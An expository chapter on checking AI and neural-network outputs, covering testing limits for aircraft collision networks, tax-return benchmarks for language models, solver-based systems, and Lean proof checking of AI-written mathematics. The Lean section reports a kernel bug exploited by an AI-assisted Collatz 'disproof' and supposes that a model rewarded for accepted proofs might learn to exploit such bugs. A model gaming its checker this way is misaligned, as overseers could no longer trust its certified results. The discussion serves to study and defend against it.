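A developer might hope to skip the proofs and test the networks for long enough. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. It passes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives

np = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would have had a more than 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. The earlier estimate for the adding contest uses this rule.

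Civil aviation aims for less than one failure of the most serious kind per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and it applies equally to a neural network. Testing would also have to start again whenever developers retrained the network, and the result would be valid only if the test flights resembled real ones.

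Bak and Tran's simulations with different starting altitudes show how such testing can mislead. They averaged 0.07 unsafe encounters per batch of 1.5 million, so about 93% of batches would contain none. A developer who ran one batch would probably see no unsafe encounters and could correctly conclude that the failure rate was below 2 in a million, but some encounters would still be unsafe.

Aviation authorities therefore look at how developers build software as well as how it performs. Developers of conventional flight software must trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it. But each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 fitted weights, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favors starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance the same year for machine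 learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it published its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation.

### Where verification stops

A property proved about a network may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because of rounding. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds every intermediate result, and even the order of the operations can change the answer. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a difference can change which advisory the network selects when two have nearly equal scores.

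In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding error to attack verifiers. They found an efficient way to search for inputs that break a guarantee a verifier has already given, and constructed networks that make another verifier return wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that a guarantee about the ideal network is the wrong goal because the deployed network differs from it. Reluplex is also vulnerable to rounding error. It uses rounded arithmetic for speed and regularly checks how much error has built up, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee its results. Rounding the inputs to a grid and running the network on each grid point avoids the problem, provided the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic in exactly the same way.

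Network size also limits verification. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, while a language model has billions of weights. Newer verifiers can handle much larger networks than Reluplex could, though often only for small regions around particular inputs. Researchers compare their tools in an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The seventh contest took place in Lisbon in 2026. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran every tool on standard hardware to compare the tools' speed and how well they handled larger problems.

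Every problem in such a contest comes with a property that somebody has written down. This is possible for aircraft because a near-collision is defined by distances of 500 feet and 100 feet. A self-driving car needs a property such as "if there is a pedestrian in the picture, the network reports one", but no one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, just as no one can define a face that way. If someone could, the car could use that definition instead of the network.

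Researchers often prove a substitute called local robustness. A network is robust at an input if changing each of the input's numbers by up to a small amount δ never changes the answer. Katz and colleagues tested this at five points on one of the aircraft networks. At one point, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but some change of up to 0.05 did. For a photograph, the equivalent proof shows that changing the pixels by up to δ will not change the label, but not that the label is right. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof guarantees that it will also miss the pedestrian in every version altered by up to δ.

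## Tax returns: exact rules applied to ordinary documents

A tax authority defines almost every line of a tax return, whereas no one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The instructions for Form 1040, the main US income tax form, specify which amounts to add, which table to use and when to enter zero. But the facts are scattered across wage statements, receipts and people's memories, and someone has to work out which line each fact affects.

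Tax software relies on a tax engine, a conventional program that applies the published rules to a taxpayer's details and fills in the return. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the engine's job. Its 51 cases came from the tests that the company Column Tax runs on its own engine. Tax experts made up the taxpayers, and the engine confirmed the correct returns. The cases were fairly simple, covering only federal tax for 2024, common kinds of income such as wages and dividends, and a few credits.

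Each model received every fact it needed in labeled fields, so it did not have to read documents or ask questions. A return counted as correct only if the amount on every evaluated line matched exactly. The table shows each model's best results across five settings for how long it could reason.

| Model | Returns fully correct | Returns within $5 on every line | Lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
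| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got about a third of returns entirely right even though 19% of its lines were wrong, because its errors clustered in the other returns. One mistake carries over to every later line that uses the wrong number. Each model did every return four times, and some returns came out right on one run and wrong on another.

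### A return that is wrong by $3

One test case is a head of household, roughly an unmarried person who supports a relative, with two jobs. Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax like this:

1. The wages are $32,456 + $15,444 = $47,900.
2. Subtracting the standard deduction of $21,900 leaves a taxable income of $26,000.
3. The tax is 10% of the first $16,550, which is $1,655, plus 12% of the remaining $9,450, which is $1,134. The total is $2,789.

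The arithmetic is right, but the correct tax is $2,792. Anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 must use the official Tax Table, which groups incomes into bands, mostly $50 wide. The entry for $26,000 to $26,050 is the tax on the band's midpoint, $26,025, which is $1,655 + 12% of $9,475 = $2,792. The model used the percentage brackets, which is how most people think income tax works. For incomes in the table, the two methods differ by only a few dollars. Bock and colleagues say this mistake often explains why models did so much better when answers were allowed to be off by $5.

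Other mistakes were larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated a health insurance credit using the official 2024 poverty line of $15,060, but the 2024 form uses the previous year's figure of $14,580. Claude Sonnet 4 found $1,222 of interest, subtracted a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early, and reported only $10 of interest. The taxpayer can deduct the penalty, but on a different form. Models also often failed to work out who qualifies for credits such as the Child Tax Credit.

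### Reading, choosing and calculating

Preparing a return has three stages: reading the facts, choosing the rules that apply to them, and calculating the result. Which stages are exact depends on the tool. In the head-of-household case, the model got the facts and the calculation right but chose the wrong rule for the tax.

| Method | Reading the facts | Choosing the rule | Calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
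| Model alone | Model | Model | Model |
| Model with a calculator | Model | Model | Exact |
| Model with a tax engine | Model | Exact for the rules in the engine | Exact |

A calculator would have confirmed the wrong answer of $2,789. A tax engine would return $2,792, because its programmers built in the requirement to use the table. But if the model swaps two digits when it reads a wage statement and enters $23,456 instead of $32,456, the engine will return $1,712, which is the correct tax on a wage $9,000 too low.

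The first two stages can be hard to separate. Whether a cousin counts as a dependent depends partly on facts, such as where the cousin lived, and partly on the legal definition. An engine can apply the definition only if someone has asked the right questions and entered truthful answers.

### Scores in 2026

Han, Takashima and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Law And Order* how newer models scored on TaxCalcBench cases for tax year 2025. GPT-6 got 38% of returns fully correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 got 40% each. With web search, the scores rose to 66% for GPT-6, 64% for Opus 5.5 and 48% for Fable 5.1. These scores are a poor measure of progress since the 2025 test, which used a different tax year and different returns. The improvement with web search suggests that many errors came from missing or outdated rules, which a calculator could not have fixed.

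DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, also tests part of the reading stage. It withholds some of the facts in each of its 55 cases, and the model has to identify what is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. As of November 2026, Opus 5.5 had the highest share of perfect returns, with every checked field correct in 64.0% of its returns, and Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome most often, at 81.8%. DAPLab generated the correct returns with 3,142 executable rules, each linked to an official source, so it can trace an error to a particular tax issue. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average.

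Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tests models on research questions about corporate tax, with a calculator and legal search tools available. In September, nearly every model scored highest on calculation, where the best score was 88%. The best score was 73% on forms and filings and 71% on disputes and precedent, which includes deciding which rules and rulings apply. Fable 5.1 led overall, but only 49% of its answers met every requirement. Another language model graded the answers, so the scores are approximate, but they fit the pattern in the other two tests, where most of the remaining difficulty is in the steps before the arithmetic.

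### When the rules conflict with training

A developer can put the current rules in the prompt, but the model may not follow them. For example, the basic limit on deducting state and local taxes rose from $10,000 for 2024 to $40,000 for 2025. A model that learned the old limit from years of text may still apply it to a 2025 return.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more extreme case. The researchers gave models short programs and formal rules defining each symbol. One version swapped familiar meanings, so that + subtracts, − adds, and 5 + 3 equals 2. Another kept the ordinary meanings but assigned them to characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely encountered. The models had to predict the final values of the variables, name the rule for a given step, or write out every step.

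With ordinary rules, the best of the 11 models predicted up to 90% of final values correctly. With altered rules and more complicated programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. No model wrote out more than 35% of the long sequences of steps correctly. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning …?”* (2026), a summary from the NSF-Simons institute behind the study, reports that only Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently well on all three tasks. Like the other models, it failed when programs had nested loops and complicated branches.

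An ordinary interpreter, a program that runs code, would follow the swapped rules as easily as the usual ones. But the largest drops come from both strange rules and harder programs, so the conflict with training explains only part of them. A changed deduction limit is also much easier to follow than a plus sign that subtracts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The Tax Table mistake may be a milder example of the same conflict, since the model used the common method instead of the official one.

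### Programs that apply the rules

Han and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model write a tax engine instead of filling in returns. For each line of a form, the model writes a small function from the official instructions. The system then runs the functions on practice returns and compares every line with the known answer. If a line is wrong, the model rewrites that line's function, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The finished program, more than 10,000 lines long, then runs on test returns not used in its development.

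GPT-6's program got every test return right for both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 programs from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 got 85% and 72.5% of returns right, rising to 95% and 92.5% when each model debugged the whole program in its own way. The comparison with the models' unaided scores for 2025 is slightly inexact, because the models alone appear, from the percentages, to have been tested on 50 returns and the programs on 40.

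The returns on which GPT-6's program scored perfectly exercised only about 73% of its branches, so a mistake in the rest would have gone unnoticed. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got only 35% of returns right, mainly because one faulty function caused an error on the refund line for everyone who was due a refund.

In another approach, people write the rules and the model only turns a description of a case into formal facts. A program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, then derives the answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) compared this with giving a model the full text of the statutes and asking for the tax due. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) lists the results. GPT-5 alone got 76% of cases right and 24% wrong. With hand-coded rules and the option of not answering, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and left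 48% unanswered. With the same setup, OpenAI's o3 improved on both measures, from 56% right and 44% wrong to 68% right and 7% wrong.

The cases come from SARA, a collection that has been public since 2020, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. To test for this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed numbers in the statutes and the cases. They concluded that memorized test data had inflated the scores of models used without a solver, and that systems with a solver handled the changes better.

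### Routing questions to solvers

A system also has to decide when to use a solver. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (September 2026) describe a system that makes this decision with a router instead of the language model. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, and uses a small language model, Phi-4-mini. The router classifies each question as arithmetic, algebra, logic or a word problem. It sends the first three kinds to exact solvers and only word problems to the model.

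The router sorts questions by their form. It replaces words and symbols with 12 kinds of label, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A finite automaton then checks whether the sequence fits a category. Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns the automata from membership and equivalence queries. Here, a check against 40 labeled questions replaced the equivalence query, so the router is not guaranteed to sort every question correctly.

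| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens per word problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 98.3% |
| Router, up to 30 tokens per word problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 78.0% |
| Model writes a program for each question | 96% | 88% | 16% | 88% | 72.0% |
| Model calls the same solvers itself | 95% | 76% | 59% | 5% | 58.7% |
| Model alone | 48% | 40% | 53% | 8% | 37.3% |

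When the model had to call the solvers itself, it often didn't use the logic solver at all and made formatting errors in its calls to the algebra solver. The router avoids both problems. Logic questions account for 21 of the 26 percentage points of its lead over the program-writing model, so the lead is less general than it looks. The small model could rarely turn those questions into working code, but a larger model would probably write better programs. The model alone could write at most 30 tokens, too few for most word problems.

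The test was also narrow, with 25 questions in each category. The logic and word problems each came from a single existing collection, so the categories were easy to tell apart. An earlier version with hand-written rules also sorted every question correctly. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual wording could mislead the router.

With those hand-written rules and the longer limit, the system failed on only one question, whose wording is ambiguous in a way no solver can resolve. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The expected total is 200, which is right if he buys 40 fewer corns than the 60 cannolis he just bought. The model subtracted 40 from all 100 cannolis and got 240. Sadhu and colleagues explain the expected answer by subtracting 40 from the original 40 cannolis, but that would give 180.

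### Checking the facts that go in

A solver will also derive a wrong answer from an invented fact. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restricts which facts a model may supply. Suppose a contract requires suppliers to accept audits and requires anyone who accepts audits to keep records. The model may supply the fact that Acme is a supplier if the text supports it, but only the solver may derive that Acme must keep records. The system reads each case twice and gives no answer if the results disagree.

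The test used 240 legal questions that take two to four steps. Half of the questions lack a link in the middle, so the conclusion does not follow. The best method without a solver got 87.9% right, and its mistakes were all on the questions with a missing link. A solver working from a single reading got 98.8% right. The full system, with its restrictions and second reading, got 97.1% right and left the other seven questions unanswered, so it gave no wrong answers.

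The solver therefore accounts for the gain in accuracy, and the extra controls mainly determine which answers the system gives. By Li and colleagues' cost formula, the controls prevented two wrong answers but left six more questions unanswered. The controls are worthwhile only if a wrong answer costs more than three times as much as no answer, even before counting the extra computation.

The medical test used 1,100 questions that each require one of 55 standard calculators, such as a formula for a risk score. With DeepSeek as the language model, the system answered 67% of the questions and got 95% of those right, or 63.5% of all questions. When DeepSeek also answered the remaining questions without the checks, overall accuracy rose to 90.4%, compared with 85.5% for DeepSeek with reference material and no solver. But a user who needs checked answers cannot rely on those additional answers.

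### Withholding an answer and correcting it

On a public test about contracts, Li and colleagues added a step in which a model compared the extracted facts with the source text again. With DeepSeek, 252 answers were wrong even though two readings had agreed. The added step withheld 63 of them, but also 51 right answers. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 wrong answers and 14 right ones.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a similar result for six reliability layers, which are extra steps that check or revise a model's output. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not correct them. Replacing generated text with fixed lookups improved reliability more. InfoQ recommends tracking yield, the share of all records that are usable, as well as accuracy. In the medical test above, accuracy was 95% but yield was only 63.5%. If a model extracts 80 of 100 records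 correctly, a later step that can only accept or reject them can deliver at most 80 correct records.

Voting corrected errors in the Tower of Hanoi, but it helps much less when an ambiguous document leads the model to the same misreading every time. Withholding answers is still useful if a person can handle the withheld cases. An accountant who reviews 48% of returns does about half the work of one who reviews them all, provided the other returns are very rarely wrong.

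### The cost and limits of hand-written rules

Coding tax rules by hand is expensive. The US government's free filing system, Direct File, cost at least $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to Han and colleagues. Bock and colleagues count only about a dozen US tax engines ever built, and the tax rules they implement run to more than 75,000 pages. Legislators also keep changing the law, so the code needs continual updates.

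Small slips in applying the rules can also have large effects. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found one in the program that generates a tax benchmark's answer key. One line of a form requires the taxpayer to subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case, the program subtracted $8,192 from $7,102 and kept the result of −$1,090. It therefore calculated a $387 refund for someone who owed $703. Correcting the error changed 27 of the benchmark's 300 answers, so models that followed the rule could have been marked wrong.

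Xiao and Cai also found a program with two errors that cancelled out. It counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption, so the total of $4,000 was still correct and testing that case would never have revealed either error. In Han and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 wrote a function for a Virginia tax form. The function searched for the label "SpouseDOB" without the colon that follows it on the form, so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older.

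Rules also apply only to particular dates. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a hand-coded rule for 2018 matched an established tax simulator to within $1 on all 200 returns from that year. But the researchers found three discrepancies between the simulator and generated rules across several tax years.

Language models can reduce the cost by drafting the rules, as GPT-6 did. People or other programs can then check the draft once instead of checking every return. When Han and colleagues compared 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with reference versions, an AI coding tool proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of those seven cases. In the other, the reference version was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

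Vague legal language is a more basic obstacle. US tax law lets a business deduct a "reasonable" salary, and no formula determines whether $400,000 is reasonable for the owner's brother. A person or a model has to judge that before an engine can apply the answer exactly. A model can compare the salary with those in earlier court cases, which is a sensible use of approximation, but no program can check whether its judgment is correct. Han and colleagues chose tax forms because officials have already turned much of the law into concrete steps, so the perfect score applies to the part of tax law that is easiest to program.

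## Mathematical proofs: AI writes, a small program checks

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, but not whether $400,000 is a reasonable salary. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. The checker used in most recent AI mathematics is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. Lean is a language for writing statements and proofs and a program that checks them. Because Lean rejects incorrect proofs, a language model can be useful for writing proofs even if it is usually wrong.

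### A theorem and its proof

The sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a person or a model can state and prove this as follows:

```
theorem even_sum (m n a b : Nat)
    (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    m + n = 2 * (a + b) := by
  rw [hm]
  rw [hn]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement, which concerns four natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The assumptions hm and hn are that m is twice a and that n is twice b. The conclusion is that m + n is twice a + b, and therefore even. The last three lines are the proof. The command "rw", short for "rewrite", replaces an expression with one that is equal to it.

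| Step | Reason | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | m + n = 2(a + b) |
| 1 | m is 2a | 2a + n = 2(a + b) |
| 2 | n is 2b | 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) |
| 3 | Multiplying out 2(a + b) gives 2a + 2b | 2a + 2b = 2a + 2b, which is true |

If the author had mistakenly written 2(a × b) in the conclusion, the formula would still be right for 4 + 4, where a and b are both 2, so testing that sum would not reveal the error. In Lean, the first two steps would leave 2a + 2b = 2(a × b). The third step would fail because there is no sum to multiply out, and no other valid step could finish the proof.

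Users do not have to trust the rewrite command, a helper program that turns each short line into a fully detailed proof in Lean's low-level language. A small program called the kernel works out what each part of that proof establishes and compares the result with the statement being proved. If a bug in the helper produces an invalid step, the kernel rejects it.

The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how. As with a Sudoku checker, one success is enough, so a model that writes 999 wrong proofs and one correct one has proved the theorem. Unlike a completed Sudoku grid, which solves a single puzzle, the proof above covers infinitely many pairs of numbers.

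Authors can also leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Anyone relying on a proof should confirm that it has no such gaps and adds no axioms of its own (assumptions accepted without proof).

### When the kernel has a bug

The kernel belongs to a proof's trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on without proving it. Keeping the kernel small makes mistakes in it less likely. A second kernel can catch some of the remaining mistakes, because if two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. The Lean project lists several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) also set out to prove parts of the kernel correct, and found and fixed a bug in the process.

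In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no gaps and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which quotes the Lean developers' account, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick three days later to a short proof of "False". Anything follows from a false statement, so the bug could have been used to prove any statement. The developers released a fix one hour after his report.

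Nanoda, the second kernel, did not have the same bug, but according to the release notes from Lean (2026), it had recently had one of its own, and a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers report that for other bugs in Lean's kernel, also checking with nanoda would have prevented an invalid proof from being accepted.

Accidental errors are very unlikely to fit a kernel bug exactly, so an unreliable author is not much of a threat. An author that looks for bugs is more dangerous. A model rewarded during training for every accepted proof might learn to exploit kernel bugs if that is easier than doing the mathematics. Checking each proof with several independent kernels makes this much harder, though not impossible.

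### Learning from accepted proofs

A kernel can check a proof but cannot find one. If 50 steps are possible at each point in a proof, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences of 20 steps, far too many to try. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three steps each time, about 3.5 billion sequences remain, and a search can abandon most of them early.

AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, combined a network with Lean in this way:

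1. The network receives what remains to prove and proposes several next steps. It also estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be.
2. Lean carries out each proposed step. An invalid step produces an error, and a valid one leaves a new goal.
3. The search continues from the most promising goals until it completes a proof or runs out of time.
4. When Lean accepts a proof, training makes the network more likely to choose similar steps in similar situations. The improved network then tries more problems.

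Lean checked every proof that counted as a success, so the network never learned from a wrong proof that looked convincing. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean to give the network enough practice. Its mistranslations did little harm, because the network could still try to prove or disprove the resulting formal statements.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Human experts first translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

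### VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026 AI models proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It compares two calculations on a matrix, a square grid of numbers. For a matrix with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second,

determinant = ad − bc, and permanent = ad + bc.

For a larger matrix, both calculations add up many products. Each product multiplies one entry from every row, with no two entries in the same column. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, and the permanent does not. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 billion billion such products, so computing them one by one would be very slow.

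The minus signs make a shortcut possible. Standard methods compute the determinant of an n × n matrix in a number of operations that grows roughly as n³. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that this conjecture is equivalent to VP ≠ VNP for ordinary numbers. VP is a class of formulas that are easy to compute by addition and multiplication, and VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent.

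Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant and the logarithm has base 2. Any power nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n), so the bound overtakes it once c · (log n)^(1/3) is greater than k. This may take a very large matrix. If c were 1, the bound would overtake n³ only beyond 134 million rows. OpenAI's proof, published later the same day, gives a slightly lower bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so there is still a wide gap between what is possible and what the proofs rule out.

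Neither proof settles P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow points out that a program restricted to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than an ordinary one.

An internal Claude research model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points, as 张 (2026) notes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

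Without the Lean proof, experts would have had to work through all 70 pages of the paper before they could rely on the theorem. Lean checked every step before any mathematician had read the proof through. To be sure of the theorem, a reader now has to examine only its formal statement and the definitions behind it. For example, the definition of a calculation should allow it to reuse intermediate results. If it did not, the kernel would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be weaker than Valiant's conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that, for another release, there are twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

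### Proofs by the million lines

Other computer-checked proofs from 2026 are much longer. In September, Claude produced the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The Lean code for the Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines long, as Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI also published a Lean version of its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

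Checking proofs of this size takes a powerful computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to run the Fermat proof on his own computer, which quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the code until he had seen Lean accept it, he writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded.

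A checked proof can also be almost impossible to learn from. In October, OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, though she had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. A kernel can confirm that a theorem is true but cannot explain why, which mathematicians usually also want to know.

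### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and language models can do the same. At the 2025 olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems in English, within the contestants' time limit and without Lean. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed days and human translators. The 2025 solutions were enough for a gold medal, but people had to grade them.

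Such proofs are faster to write, often easier to follow, and possible in fields where nobody has written the necessary Lean definitions. But the risk of a mistake grows with every step, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi. A human reader catches many mistakes but may miss a small one, such as a wrong sign, in a long proof.

According to Xena, OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. These are a small share of the papers without Lean code, though readers may not have found every error yet.

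However, the Lean code published with a paper does not always prove its main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw the code and did not check what it stated would have wrongly assumed that it proved the main result.

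A developer might hope to use a language model instead of a kernel to check the steps. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested how well 24 models write, check and repair proofs. Their notation was formal, so a program could grade every answer, and simple enough to fit in a short prompt. The problems were abstract, so models could not rely on remembered mathematics.

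Scores varied widely between models. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On a harder one, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini had done slightly better than o3 on a well-known mathematics exam. All five models date from 2025. The strongest models in the study did well on several basic tasks, but none could solve the hardest ones. The grading program ignored small slips of notation and looked for the first real error. Its results showed that models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out.

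Models also contradicted themselves, often using an invalid step in a proof and then rejecting the same step when Arkoudas and Batzoglou presented it alone. A model may therefore catch some of its own errors by rereading its proof one step at a time. But its confidence is a poor guide to which proofs need rereading. In one task, where models had to fill in missing steps in a chain of equations and state their confidence, many were far too confident. Accepting only high-confidence answers would not have reliably filtered out the wrong ones.

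### The right proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to translate the original question into that statement without changing its meaning.

Some mistranslations are easy to discover. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Xena gives a Lean version of the theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it, so an author who keeps failing to prove it has a reason to reread the statement.

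A mistranslation that makes a false claim provable is more dangerous. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found one that starts from the equation 3ˣ = 5. In essence, the original reasoning was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. To test a translation program called Kimina, they changed 45 to 51, which makes the reasoning wrong. A faithful translation would have kept the mistake:

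- If x is a real number, x can be about 1.465, which makes 3ˣ equal to 5. Then 3ˣ⁺² is 45 and not 51, so the formal statement is false and Lean will not accept a proof of it.
- If x is a natural number, 3ˣ can be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. The assumption is impossible, so the statement "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" is true.

The second case follows the ordinary rules of logic. If there are no unicorns in this room, "every unicorn in this room is purple" and "every unicorn in this room is green" are both true. Kimina had made x a natural number, so a prover could find a valid Lean proof of a wrong step. When the step correctly ended in 45, Kimina made x a real number, as it should have.

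Cornish and colleagues call it "silent correction" when a system translates an incorrect claim into a provable statement. This is especially harmful if someone uses Lean to check a model's chain of thought, because a wrong step then gets a certificate. To measure how often it happens, they took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it wrong. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. A separate program then tried to prove each translation and its negation.

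All four specialized translators in the test often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but it was also the most likely to make this error on the three harder sets of problems. A likely reason for the error is that developers train such translators on statements with correct proofs, so the translators learn to produce something provable whether or not the input is true. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, were less likely to make it. The test can show that a translation is unfaithful but can't confirm that it is faithful, because a translator could also turn a true claim into a different true statement.

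### How many translations are faithful

Lean rejects a statement that breaks its grammar or uses an undefined term, so developers often measure translators by how many of their statements compile, meaning that Lean accepts them. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with faithfulness on 227 statements from university textbooks. Its main system was GPT-5.2 with a search tool, a drafting tool and access to Lean's error messages. Of the system's statements, 87.2% compiled, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful.

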